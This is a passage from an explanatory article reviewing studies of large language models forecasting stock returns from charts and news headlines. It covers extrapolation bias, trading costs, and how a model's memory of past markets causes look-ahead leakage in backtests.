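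The most specific prompt reduced the extrapolation by about 30%. The general warning about biases did not help, even though GPT-4o can list extrapolation among investors' common mistakes when asked. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models may not be very different. In Wang's chart tests, the trend coefficient was 0.216 for GPT-4o and 0.200 for GPT-5.3.

GPT-4o's forecast ranges were also too narrow. Chen and colleagues gave it up to ten years of monthly returns for randomly chosen stocks and asked for a range that would contain the next month's return 80% of the time. The 485 usable ranges contained it 69% of the time. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same historical returns would have contained it 78% of the time. Returns were above GPT-4o's range in 19% of cases and below it in 11%. Yet its central forecasts were too optimistic, averaging 2.0% a month when the returns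 in the prompts had averaged 1.4%. The forecasts were too high for a typical month but left too little room for the very large gains that individual stocks occasionally make. With the revised prompts, at most 72% of returns fell inside the range.

GPT-4o's optimism depended on the type of chart. Chen and colleagues plotted the same 12 months of data for each stock either as a line showing the price or as bars showing the monthly returns. GPT-4o forecast returns above the historical average from the bars and below it from the line, a difference of 1.76 percentage points a month.

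## News text: from headlines to a forecast

News can contain information that a stock's price doesn't reflect yet, if only for a few minutes, whereas a chart contains only past prices, which traders have already seen. Researchers who use LLMs to forecast returns from news often ask the model whether a headline is good or bad for the stock, rather than asking for a price or a direction. They estimate separately what prices do after good and bad news.

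The model labels each headline good, bad or neutral, and the labels become scores of +1, −1 and 0. The researcher adds up the scores for each stock and day, or for the whole market over a month, and fits an equation to the returns that followed:

r(i, t+1) = a + b·S(i, t) + error.

S(i, t) is the total score of stock i's headlines on day t, and r(i, t+1) is the stock's return over the next period. Two good headlines and a neutral one give a total of 2. If the coefficient b is 0.1%, the forecast for that stock is 0.2 percentage points higher than for a stock with a total of zero. The coefficient is close to zero if prices adjust to news at once, and negative if traders usually overreact. Because the data determine b, the language model only has to score the headlines, not predict how the market will react.

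An early test combined the two tasks. Xie, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The Wall Street Neophyte*, had ChatGPT predict the movement of individual stocks from tweets and past prices. ChatGPT generally did no better than logistic regression. A poor score in such a test doesn't show whether the model misread the tweets or whether the tweets contained nothing useful.

### Headlines about US companies

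The best-known study of the labeling method is *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* by Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023, last revised October 2025). It covers about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The training data of their GPT-4 version end in September 2021, so the model was not trained on what happened next. About two thirds of the headlines come from press releases. Lopez-Lira and Tang dropped repeated news and headlines that only reported a rise or fall in the stock.

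Researchers told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and to answer YES if a headline was good for the company's stock price in the short term, NO if it was bad, and UNKNOWN if it was uncertain. In one example, the insurer Cigna gave up its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and announced a large share buyback. A commercial sentiment score rated this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's shareholders could lose the premium that a buyer would have paid.

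Each day, Lopez-Lira and Tang formed a portfolio that bought the stocks with positive scores and sold short those with negative scores. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, and gains if the price falls. The market's overall movement largely cancels out between the two sides, so the results reflect forecasts of individual stocks rather than of an index.

They split the return into a first reaction and a later drift. For overnight news, the reaction runs from the previous close to the market's opening, and the drift from the opening to that day's close. For news during trading hours, the reaction runs from the previous close to 15 minutes after the headline, and the drift from that day's close to the next.

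| | Overnight news, reaction | Overnight news, drift | Intraday news, reaction | Intraday news, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks with good news | +1.27% | +0.08% | +1.33% | +0.19% |
| Stocks with bad news | −1.79% | −0.26% | −3.11% | −0.31% |
| Long-short portfolio | 3.06% | 0.34% | 4.44% | 0.50% |
| Days with a profit | 93.3% | 58.1% | 88.8% | 54.7% |

Investors can't earn the return from a stock's first reaction to news unless they know the news in advance. The reaction columns test reading, and they show that GPT-4 interprets headlines much as investors do. The intraday reaction also includes any price change between the previous close and the headline.

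The 93.3% is the share of days on which the portfolio made money, not the share of headlines that GPT-4 got right. Averaging over many stocks makes the daily figure much higher than the share of correct calls. If a portfolio holds 41 stocks, all the moves are the same size, and each call has an independent 60% chance of being right, most of the calls will be right on about 90% of days.

Investors could trade only on the drift. The strategy made a profit on 58.1% of 670 days, which is about four standard errors above 50%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It earned another 0.19% on the following day and nothing significant after that, so Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that prices absorb this kind of news in about two days.

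Most of the drift is in small companies. Lopez-Lira and Tang fitted an equation like the one above to individual headlines, with separate terms for each company and each date. Going from a bad headline to a good one raised the day's drift by 32 basis points on average. The implied increase was about 98 basis points for companies small enough to fall in the smallest fifth of the New York Stock Exchange, and about 17 for the rest. After bad news, the largest third of companies showed no drift. Most members of the S&P 500 would be in that third.

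The price reaction also depended on the type of news. After earnings reports and clinical trial results, prices reacted strongly in the direction GPT-4 predicted and then stopped moving. They continued to drift after dividend announcements, share dealings by company insiders, and presentations at healthcare conferences. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that such news is harder for investors to interpret or to trade on.

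A model that could predict the first reaction to news could not necessarily predict the drift. Trades based on FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, made money on 90% of days for the first reaction but on only 48% for the drift. FinBERT labeled three quarters of the overnight headlines neutral, so the comparison with GPT-4 is uneven. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as GPT-4, with an average drift return of 0.29% a day, but its returns were more erratic and its short positions covered only about six stocks a day.

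Stocks with bad news contributed 26 of the 34 basis points. Lopez-Lira and Tang explain this by the cost and difficulty of short selling, which mean that prices take longer to reflect bad news. Another possible reason is that small companies' stocks fall after any news, good or bad. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) reports a test of this over a later window, from 5 to 20 trading days after the event. One strategy bet against the direction of news about product launches and partnerships at small companies, and another sold short every small company that had been in the news. Both had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, so using the direction of the news did not improve the ratio.

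A general decline of this kind could make the short side of a portfolio look better than the long side, but it wouldn't explain why stocks with good news did better than stocks with bad news. Lopez-Lira and Tang find that difference even when their regression compares each company with its own average. So the drift over the first day or two probably depends on the content of the news, but it is less certain how much of the drift comes from the long side and how much from the short side.

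### What trading costs leave, and the decline since 2021

Before trading costs, the overnight strategy gained about 700% from October 2021 to May 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang recalculated the gain with several trading costs per round trip (one purchase and one sale). The gain was over 300% at 5 basis points and over 100% at 10, but the strategy was unprofitable at 20.

The portfolio replaces nearly all its holdings every day, on both the long and the short side. Lopez-Lira and Tang put the turnover at about 190% a day, so a cost of 20 basis points takes away about 38 basis points a day, more than the 34 the strategy earns. Trading more slowly hardly helped. When they adjusted only a quarter of the portfolio each day, the Sharpe ratio after a cost of 10 basis points was 1.34, compared with 1.29 for the full strategy.

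Costs also tend to be highest for the small stocks where the drift is strongest. Without the smallest companies and stocks priced at $5 or less, the strategy still gained over 300% before costs. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the drift.

The strategy also became less profitable over time. Its Sharpe ratio before costs was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see the decline as suggestive evidence that investors had started to use LLMs, so that prices reflected the news faster, but they acknowledge that changing market conditions may have contributed.

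The timing only partly fits this explanation. The largest fall was between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until November 2022. The first and last figures also come from short periods. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is roughly 2 for a single quarter and 1.5 for five months, so the decline from 6.54 to 1.22 is only about twice its standard error. The last figure is consistent with no profit, but also with no decline since 2023.

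### Chinese news and Chinese stocks

Some researchers use the LLM to turn each article into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, instead of a label. They then train a simple statistical model to predict returns from those numbers. This requires many past articles with known returns, whereas GPT-4 can label a headline without any. Lopez-Lira and Tang tested both methods on overnight news. Trading on the better of their two embedding models produced a Sharpe ratio of 2.53, compared with 2.97 for GPT-4's labels.

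Tan, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Large Language Models and Return Prediction in China*, used embeddings to forecast returns on mainland Chinese stocks, known as A-shares. From 28 million Chinese articles they kept about 2.2 million, each about a single company. Six openly available models, including Chinese versions of BERT and the newer ChatGLM and Baichuan, produced the embeddings. With x for an article's embedding and β for the weights that the statistical model learns, the "tone" of the article is

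tone = exp(x·β) / (1 + exp(x·β)).

The forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the stock will rise the next day. Tan, Wu and Zhang first fitted the weights to data from 2008 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2019. They then extended the training data one year at a time, testing on the following year each time, up to 2023.

Each morning, the strategy bought the tenth of stocks whose news had the most positive tone and sold short the tenth whose news had the most negative, holding both until the next morning. It gave larger companies more weight so that tiny stocks could not dominate the result. The return on the stocks bought minus the return on those sold short was between 35% and 67% a year, depending on the model. A second version, which forecast the size of the return instead of its sign, earned between 34% and 48%.

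Yet the models predicted the direction of the next day's return correctly only 51.9% to 52.8% of the time. Tan, Wu and Zhang compare this with 50% for random guessing. Always guessing "no rise" may have scored higher than 50%, because they count a return of zero as a failure to rise.

Large profits and low accuracy are compatible here. The correlation between forecasts and returns was about 0.02 for the best models, and the standard deviation of a stock's daily return was 3.85%. If forecasts are normally distributed, the averages of the top and bottom tenths are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The expected difference in their returns is therefore roughly

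0.02 × 3.85% × 3.5 ≈ 0.27% a day,

or about 67% a year. The actual returns were mostly lower, but this shows how a very weak forecast can produce a large return if a portfolio applies it to many stocks every day.

The strategy is also vulnerable to trading costs. A return of 35% to 67% a year is about 14 to 27 basis points a day, calculated from opening prices before trading costs. If the portfolio replaces both sides completely every day, it breaks even at a cost of 7 to 13 basis points per round trip. Until August 2023, China charged a stamp duty of 10 basis points on every sale of shares. At that turnover, the duty alone would have taken 20 basis points a day.

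The short side is also hard to carry out, because investors in China may sell short only stocks on an official list, and only if they can find shares to borrow. The long-minus-short return is therefore best read as a measure of how much information the news contained, not as a return a typical investor could have earned.

Tan, Wu and Zhang found that the forecasts worked better for companies with more individual shareholders and for more complex news. Individuals account for about 80% of daily trading in China, and the authors argue that many of them struggle to interpret public information. As in the United States, the effect disappeared after about two days.

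### The *Wall Street Journal* and the S&P 500

The main study of the index itself is *ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025). They took 84,535 headlines and news alerts from the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* between January 1996 and December 2022, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one suggested that US stock prices were going up, going down, or neither. In an average month, 46 items were good news, 33 were bad and 182 were neutral.

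When the monthly share of good news was one standard deviation higher, the S&P 500's excess return (its return above that of a safe investment) was 1.02 percentage points higher in the same month and 0.53 points higher in the next. The share of good news explained 1.37% of the variation in the next month's return (the R²).

Bad news coincided with lower returns in the same month but did not predict returns in the next month. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the reverse for individual stocks, where most of the drift followed bad news. Chen, Tang and colleagues explain their result by arguing that investors react at once to bad news but give good news less weight when its quality is uncertain. Limits on short selling, which would explain the drift in individual stocks, matter less for an index because investors can easily bet against it. Both results can be true, but each explanation fits only one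 of them.

To imitate a real forecaster, Chen, Tang and colleagues estimated the relation from data up to the end of 2005, forecast January 2006, and then repeated this each month with the new data added. They compared the squared errors with those from always forecasting the average of past returns:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (squared errors of the news forecast) / (squared errors of the past average).

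A positive value means the news improved the forecast. The value was 1.17% for the share of good news and −2.55% for the share of bad news. A combination of 14 standard economic predictors, such as interest rates and dividend yields, scored −0.41%. The news forecast gained most of its advantage in 2008–2010 and 2021–2022.

The relation was also stronger when the economy was weak. Chen, Tang and colleagues split the months by an index of national economic activity. When activity was below its average over the previous five years, a one-standard-deviation increase in good news was followed by a return 0.71 points higher the next month. When activity was above that average, the effect was 0.12 points. The difference is not much larger than its likely error. It is clearer for average returns over the next six months, where the effect was 0.97 points when activity was below average and −0.03 when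 it was above. Chen, Tang and colleagues suggest that investors are slow to believe good news in bad times.

Other models and prompts gave weaker results on the same headlines. The table shows how many percentage points higher the next month's return was when the share of good news was one standard deviation higher. A t-statistic of about 2 or more is significant at the usual 5% level.

| How the headlines were labeled | Effect on next month's return | t-statistic | R² |
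|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, "going up" or "going down" | 0.53 | 2.22 | 1.37% |
| GPT-3.5, trained further on 300 labeled headlines | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.23% |
| GPT-3.5, "optimistic" or "pessimistic" | 0.43 | 1.92 | 0.88% |
| GPT-3.5, "positive" or "negative" | 0.43 | 1.84 | 0.88% |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 1.56 | 0.66% |
| BERT | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00% |
| Lists of positive and negative words | −0.23 | −0.87 | 0.27% |

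BERT's failure is easy to understand, since it associated words such as "plummet" with good news. DeepSeek-R1's failure is more puzzling because it labeled about as many headlines neutral as GPT-3.5 did, and it also labeled a larger share as good news in months when the market rose. Chen, Tang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's labels reflect investors' mood while ChatGPT's reflect economic fundamentals, perhaps because ChatGPT's training focused more on English.

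GPT-4's result doesn't fit that explanation well, because GPT-4 is the stronger model of English but predicted the next month less well than GPT-3.5. Chen, Tang and colleagues think GPT-4 was too ready to call uncertain news good or bad. The differences may also be partly chance. GPT-3.5's effect of 0.53 has a standard error of about 0.24, which is larger than the gap between the two models' effects. The evidence for forecasting the index therefore rests largely on one model, and two of its four results in the table are not significant at the 5% level.

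Nearly all the headlines also predate GPT-3.5's training cutoff in September 2021, so its training data might have included how the market reacted. In a small test on later weeks, up to December 2023, the share of good news still forecast weekly returns better than the past average did.

### What an R² of 1.37% means for calling direction

An R² can be translated into an approximate accuracy. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed, and rises and falls are equally common, a forecaster who only calls the direction will be right with probability

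½ + arcsin(√R²) / π.

An R² of 1.37% gives an accuracy of 53.7%, but the benchmark is the accuracy of always forecasting "up". Chen, Tang and colleagues report a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.30 for the market from 2006 to 2022. Under the same assumption of normality, the monthly excess return is positive about 53.4% of the time, so always forecasting "up" is right that often. Adding the news forecast raises the accuracy to about 54.7%, which is two or three more correct calls over the 204 months of the test.

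The improvement is small because the forecast differs from the constant guess in only about a quarter of months, when it falls below zero. The chance of a positive excess return is about 58% after a month with good news one standard deviation above average, and about 49% after one with good news one standard deviation below average.

Investors can still benefit from this by holding more stocks when the chance is 58% than when it is 49%. Chen, Tang and colleagues simulated an investor who moved money between the S&P 500 and safe government bills each month, borrowing up to half the value of the portfolio when the forecast was high. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market. For an investor moderately averse to risk, the strategy was worth an extra 4.92% a year, or 3.55% after a trading cost of 50 basis points.

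### From next month to tomorrow

A monthly relation is of little help in forecasting the next day's return. If the 0.53 points build up evenly over 21 trading days, the effect on a single day is about 0.025 points, while the index typically moves by about 1%. The daily R² would then be about 0.07%, and the formula above would give an accuracy of 50.8%. The effect may not build up evenly, but monthly data can't show on which days it occurs.

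The studies of individual stocks use daily data but don't fill this gap. Lopez-Lira and Tang cancel out the market's movement by buying some stocks and selling others. Tan, Wu and Zhang discard economic and industry news that they cannot match to a company, the kind most likely to move an index.

Chen, Tang and colleagues describe their study as the first to test whether ChatGPT can forecast the stock market as a whole. In February 2025, they were still working on a version that uses Chinese text and the Chinese market. For daily data, they cite a 2007 study in which Paul Tetlock counted words instead of using a language model. He found that pessimistic news predicted the market's movement over the following days, but that the effect reversed within five days. Optimistic news did not predict the market's movement, which is the opposite of what Chen, Tang and colleagues found in monthly data.

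The people who bet on the S&P 500 after seeing the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page were right only 51.5% of the time. An LLM that reads the front page on the day it appears has a harder task. If its true accuracy were 50.8%, it would take about 14,500 trading days, or 58 years, to distinguish its forecasts from coin flips.

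## Leakage: how a model's memory of past markets enters a test

Leakage, or look-ahead bias, occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecast, either through the inputs or through the model's memory.

### Through the inputs or through memory

Leaks through the inputs can affect any forecasting method. A chart may include a bar from after the forecast date, or a news archive may hold an article with corrections that an editor made a week later. Adjusted prices can leak information more subtly. After a ten-for-one share split, data providers divide all earlier prices by ten, so a stock that traded at $500 appears at $50. Companies usually split their shares after a large rise, so an oddly low price for a famous company is a clue that a rise was coming. Researchers can find such leaks by inspecting their data.

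Inspecting the data does not reveal what a model remembers. The simplest kind of memory is of price levels. A model that remembers the S&P 500's level on both the forecast date and a month later can tell whether the index rose just by comparing the two.

A model may also remember what happened to a company. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and its stock rose by about 318% the next trading day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the rise, and asked whether the stock had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If the same model reads the loan announcement and predicts a rise, we can't tell whether it inferred the rise from the news or remembered it.

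A model can have general hindsight about a period without having memorized a particular price or company. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might label the article optimistic, while one whose training data cover the 2008 financial crisis might label it negative, even though the article itself contains no later information.

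Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, argue that economists can manage training leakage, where texts in a researcher's sample were also in the model's training data, by choosing their models and research designs carefully. Hindsight is harder to rule out, because a model's knowledge of later events can affect how it reads an article it has never seen.

### What GPT-4o recalls about the S&P 500

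Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o's memory by asking it for facts instead of forecasts. They used the August 6, 2024 release, whose training data end in October 2023. For each trading day from January 1990 to February 2025, they gave the model the date and asked for the closing level of the S&P 500. A second version of the prompt added the closing levels of the two previous days.

| Period and prompt | Average error | Right direction from the day before | Answers |
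|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023, date only | 0.61% | 80.6% | 8,488 |
| Before October 2023, with two previous closes | 0.50% | 80.8% | 8,488 |
| From October 2023, date only | 16.87% | 45.7% | 292 |
| From October 2023, with two previous closes | 0.64% | 54.4% | 319 |

Given only the date, GPT-4o had an error of 0.61% before the cutoff and 16.87% after it. Nearly all the later answers were too low, as they would be if the model kept repeating the last levels it had learned as the market rose. It gave no answer for 62 of the 354 days after the cutoff.

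When the prompt includes previous closes, a small error in the price level is weak evidence of memory or skill. The error was almost as small after the cutoff as before it, because repeating the last close is already a good estimate. Accuracy on direction is more informative. It fell from 80.8% before the cutoff to 54.4% after it, which is within two standard errors of a coin flip. An LLM that predicts the index's daily direction correctly 80% of the time in a historical test may therefore have no forecasting ability.

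GPT-4o could also work out dates from the news. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed it each day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines, about nine at a time, with the dates removed. For headlines from before the cutoff, it named the right month and year for 90% of the days and the exact date for 47%. For later headlines, it got the month and year right 21% of the time. Removing the date from a prompt therefore does not stop a model from using what it remembers about that date.

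In another version, GPT-4o also had to give the S&P 500's level on the next trading day. The reported average error is 0.01% before the cutoff and 0.22% after it. These are probably fractions mislabeled as percentages, which would make the errors 1% and 22%, since the model misdated the later headlines by more than a year on average.

GPT-4o's memory of individual stocks was less consistent, and it was better for large companies than small ones. For month-end prices from 2014 to September 2023, its average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. It got the direction of the change from the previous month right 80% of the time for the largest and 49% for the smallest. Tests on S&P 500 companies are therefore more exposed to this leakage than tests on small companies.

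Among seven large technology companies, GPT-4o's error in recalling share prices since 1990, or since listing, ranged from 0.4% for Meta to 36% for Apple. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o remembers long price histories less well. Share splits may also explain some of the difference. Meta is the only one of the seven that did not split its shares in this period, and nearly all the errors for Apple were underestimates. GPT-4o could have recalled prices adjusted for later splits, which the researchers then compared with the original prices.

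Memory is a poor explanation for one result. When the prompt included a stock's two previous month-end prices, GPT-4o got the direction right for 72% to 76% of stocks after the cutoff, about as often as before it. No known method forecasts monthly stock returns that well, so the inputs or the scoring in this version of the test may be flawed. The collapse in accuracy after the cutoff when the prompt left out those prices is better evidence that the model was relying on memory.

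Lopez-Lira and colleagues also looked for memory in embeddings, the lists of numbers that Tan, Wu and Zhang used to forecast Chinese stocks. They embedded phrases that named an economic indicator and a date but not the indicator's value, then trained a simple regression to predict the value. For inflation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual figures, compared with 0.33 for a five-year moving average. But embeddings of the date alone did almost as well (0.88). Inflation changes slowly, so a regression can follow its recent level if the embeddings show which months are close together. The embeddings clearly encode dates, but the result is weak evidence that they encode what happened on those dates.

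### Why telling a model to ignore the future does not work

Some researchers add an instruction to the prompt, such as "use only information available before 2010". This does not change the model's parameters, which store what it learned in training.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated their S&P 500 test but told the model to use no knowledge from after the previous day. For dates before its actual training cutoff, the average error rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%, and the model still got the direction right 69.6% of the time. They also told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2015 and asked about days from 2009 to 2023. Its error was 0.05% for the years through 2015 and 0.03% for the later years, when it got the direction right 98.1% of the time.

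Stronger instructions did change the answers. In a test on US economic growth, the researchers told GPT-4o to use no information from after December 2010. When this instruction appeared only in the system message, which sets general rules for a conversation, the model correctly said whether growth was above 2.5% in 98% of later quarters. When the question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the other 13.

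Even this drop in accuracy doesn't show that the instruction worked. The researcher wants to know what the model would have answered if its training data had ended on the forecast date. Under the instruction, a correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real forecasting error or the model imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the model's answer under the instruction doesn't rule out any answer it might have given with the earlier training cutoff.

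The proof is strong because it assumes so little. With some assumptions about how memory enters a forecast, researchers can learn more.

### Measuring memory from the date alone

Gao and colleagues make such assumptions and derive a test. They first ask the model whether a company's stock closed higher or lower on a given date than on the trading day before. The prompt contains no news, and the model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the three answers. Their measure, lookahead propensity (LAP), is the model's readiness to name a direction:

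LAP = P(up) + P(down).

A LAP near 1 means the model gives a definite answer, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown". In a separate prompt, the same model labels headlines much as in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study, which gives a forecast F of 1, 0 or −1. If memory helps these forecasts, they should predict returns better when LAP is high.

To see why, write the next day's return as r = m + e, where m is the part that the news predicts and e is the surprise. A forecast contaminated by memory contains some of the surprise:

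f = m + γ·L·e.

L is how much the model remembers about that company and day, which LAP is meant to measure. γ is how much of its memory the model uses when it reads the news. If V(m) and V(e) are the variances of the two parts, then among cases with the same L, a regression of returns on forecasts has the slope

(V(m) + γL·V(e)) / (V(m) + γ²L²·V(e)).

Without contamination, γ is zero and the slope is 1 whatever the model remembers. With a little contamination, the slope rises with L. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate

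r = company and date effects + φ·F + η·LAP + δ·(F × LAP) + error,

and read a positive δ as a sign of contamination.

A δ of zero would not rule out leakage, however. Suppose the variance of surprises is 100 times that of the predictable part of returns, which is realistic for daily data. The slope then rises to about 5.5 when γL is 0.09 and falls back to 1 when γL is 1, because a perfectly remembered return looks like a perfect forecast. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the slope never falls as memory gets stronger. The problem is smaller when forecasts can only be 1, 0 or −1, since memory can't make them much more variable.

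The main sample contains 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 US companies from 2012 to 2023. All of it falls within the training period of Llama-3.3-70B, which ends in December 2023. Another 7,568 headlines come from 2024. The coefficients are in percentage points of next-day return, with t-statistics in brackets.

| | 2012–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average LAP | 0.414 | 0.000007 |
| Forecast F, on its own | 0.209 (12.18) | 0.436 (6.47) |
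| Forecast F, in the full equation (φ) | 0.141 (7.55) | 0.360 (3.63) |
| LAP (η) | 0.024 (0.22) | −2,560 (−0.12) |
| Forecast × LAP (δ) | 0.162 (3.64) | 10,172 (1.06) |

In the earlier sample, the next day's return was 0.14 points higher after a good headline than after a neutral one where LAP was 0, and 0.30 points higher where LAP was 1. At the average LAP, about a third of the forecast's effect comes from the product term. If that term measures only memory, the other two thirds would remain without memory.

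LAP's collapse in 2024 is good evidence that it depends on the training data. But a model can be ready to answer without remembering correctly. Gao and colleagues found that P(up) − P(down), the direction of the recalled answer, predicted returns (t = 3.53), but only in the half of cases with higher LAP. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference was followed by a return 0.127 points higher, when the standard deviation of returns was 4.3 points. That is a correlation of roughly 0.03, so most of the confident answers must have been little better than guesses, with Kodak an extreme case.

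The 2024 result for the product term is less convincing. It is insignificant because the sample is small, not because the effect is smaller, so it doesn't support Gao and colleagues' reading that the effect vanished once memory was impossible. The coefficient is so large because LAP hardly varied in 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP raises the forecast's effect by 0.058 points, compared with 0.067 in the earlier sample.

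Differences in volatility, rather than memory, could also produce a positive δ. The test assumes that surprises are equally variable at every level of LAP, but average LAP peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic caused unusually large price swings. If stocks move twice as much, an equally good reading of the news corresponds to a return difference twice as large in percentage points. Rerunning the test with each return divided by the stock's recent volatility would show how much this matters.

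The same study's second application, to companies' capital spending, also suggests that the recall question measures more than memory. The recalled direction significantly predicted spending in 2024 (t = 2.98), after the model's training data had ended. The regression compared companies within an industry, so the answers may have reflected which kinds of companies usually spend more.

The test shows that forecasts worked better where Llama was more likely to name a direction, but memory is only one possible reason. The forecast on its own is easier to interpret because it also predicted returns in 2024, which the model could not have memorized. All these results are about individual stocks, not the index.

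### The check on price charts

Hu and colleagues, who tested VLMs on candlestick charts, looked for memory differently. They compared GPT-4o's releases of May 13, 2024 and November 20, 2024 on forecasts made between those dates. If the later release had learned what happened in the meantime, it should have done better. Its scores were close to the earlier release's, so Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had not used actual price data from the period.

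This comparison works only if the later release had later training data. Hu and colleagues give the release dates but not the training cutoffs. Lopez-Lira and colleagues put the cutoff at October 2023 for the August 2024 release, which came out between the two being compared. All three releases likely share that cutoff, though this is unconfirmed. If they do, neither of the two models compared had any data from the test period, and they would perform alike even if GPT-4o had memorized everything before October 2023.

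The check would be weak even if the cutoffs differed. The six months contain only about four forecast dates at the main test's spacing, and Hu and colleagues say the scores are close but do not publish them.

With an October 2023 cutoff, GPT-4o's training data would cover the first nine months of the study's two-year main test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, both Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 mini all came out in 2025, after the test window, so their training data could cover most or all of it. The study doesn't report their cutoffs either. Each chart also shows a ticker and a date, which is about all that Gao and colleagues gave Llama.

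Leakage could therefore explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the better constant guess on the CSI 300 stocks. But Haiku came out within weeks of Sonnet and did slightly worse than a constant guess, and an accuracy of 53.5% is far below what GPT-4o achieved from memory on large US stocks. The recall tests did not cover Chinese stocks, which models may remember less well. Sonnet probably used little memory, if any. Giving the models the tickers and dates without the charts would be a simple test of this.

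### Does labeling news require foresight?

Chen, Tang and colleagues, who forecast the S&P 500 from *Wall Street Journal* headlines, argue that leakage hardly affects their results. Their main reason is that GPT-3.5 only has to understand what a headline means, and meanings are stable over time. They think a model trained on text up to 2006 would have labeled the headlines of January 2006 much as GPT-3.5 did.

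This is plausible for a headline such as "profits fall", but less so for news whose importance became clear only later, such as the 2007 housing article. They also asked the model whether the news suggested that stock prices were going up or down, which is closer to asking for a forecast than asking what the news meant. When they asked instead whether the news was "positive" or "negative", the answers had a slightly weaker relation with the next month's return. Either leakage or chance could explain that difference.

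Chen, Tang and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against leakage. One is that GPT-4, which they describe as trained on more and later data than GPT-3.5, forecast the market slightly less well. This would support their case if GPT-4 had later data, but according to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, older versions of both models share a cutoff of September 2021.

They also compare GPT-3.5 with BERT, a smaller model released in 2018. They argue that if GPT-3.5 benefited from training data about later years, its lead over BERT should have jumped between 2018 and 2021. The lead stayed almost constant, which is evidence against a special advantage in those years. It doesn't rule out an advantage from hindsight about earlier years, because a much larger model probably retains more information about the whole period since 1996.

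The third and most relevant piece of evidence is that weekly forecasts did not become significantly worse after September 2021. But the test ended in December 2023, only about 120 weeks later. If the monthly effect of 0.53 points builds up evenly, the weekly correlation between good news and returns is about 0.06, while a correlation estimated from 120 weeks has a standard error of about 0.09. The effect could therefore have disappeared without producing a significant difference.

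The argument that labeling needs no foresight has much better support for individual stocks than for the index, where it remains plausible but largely untested. For individual stocks, Lopez-Lira and Tang used only headlines from after GPT-4's cutoff, and Llama's labels still predicted returns in 2024.

### Filtering out remembered forecasts

If researchers could tell which forecasts came from memory, they could discard those and keep the rest. Membership inference methods estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. Most rely on the probabilities that the model assigns to the words, which should be higher for a text it was trained on.

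Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, tried to build such a filter. They used seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters, 50 large US stocks and dates from January 2019 to June 2024. One of their scores, which included the time between the forecast date and the model's cutoff, perfectly separated dates inside the training period from later ones. This result was circular because the cutoff also defines the two groups.

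A better test is to hold the date fixed and check whether the scores can identify which of the seven models had that date in their training period. The raw scores seemed to do this well, with an AUC of up to 0.99, where 0.5 is random guessing. But newer models, which have later training cutoffs, also assign higher probabilities to almost any text, so the scores simply separated newer models from older ones. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for each model's usual scores, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

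One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to show memory when examined separately, with an AUC of 0.93 over the whole period. But texts from 2019 and 2024 differ in many ways besides whether the model could have seen them. The AUC was 0.38 within three months of the cutoff, where most of those differences disappear.

The filter didn't clearly improve trading either. After costs, the Sharpe ratio was 0.22 for the average of all seven models' forecasts, 0.37 with the best version of the filter, and 0.38 when Roy and colleagues dropped the weakest model. Holding all 50 stocks in equal amounts gave 0.96. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, they had reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for the filter. They withdrew that figure after finding that they had charged trading costs only to the competing strategies and had treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days.

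These models are small and may have had little memory to filter out. Their directional accuracy was between 0.6 points lower and 4.7 points higher inside the training period than outside it, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Larger models remember more, so there would be more to filter out. But most membership inference methods need the probability of every word in a text, which commercial models often don't provide.

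## Removing leakage: masking, later data and models trained up to a date

A memory test can show that leakage is likely, and the method of Gao and colleagues detects contaminated forecasts, but neither removes the leakage. To do that, researchers can hide whatever the model might recognize, test the model only on dates after its training cutoff, use a model trained only on text from before the test period, or adjust the model's outputs.

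### Masking the news

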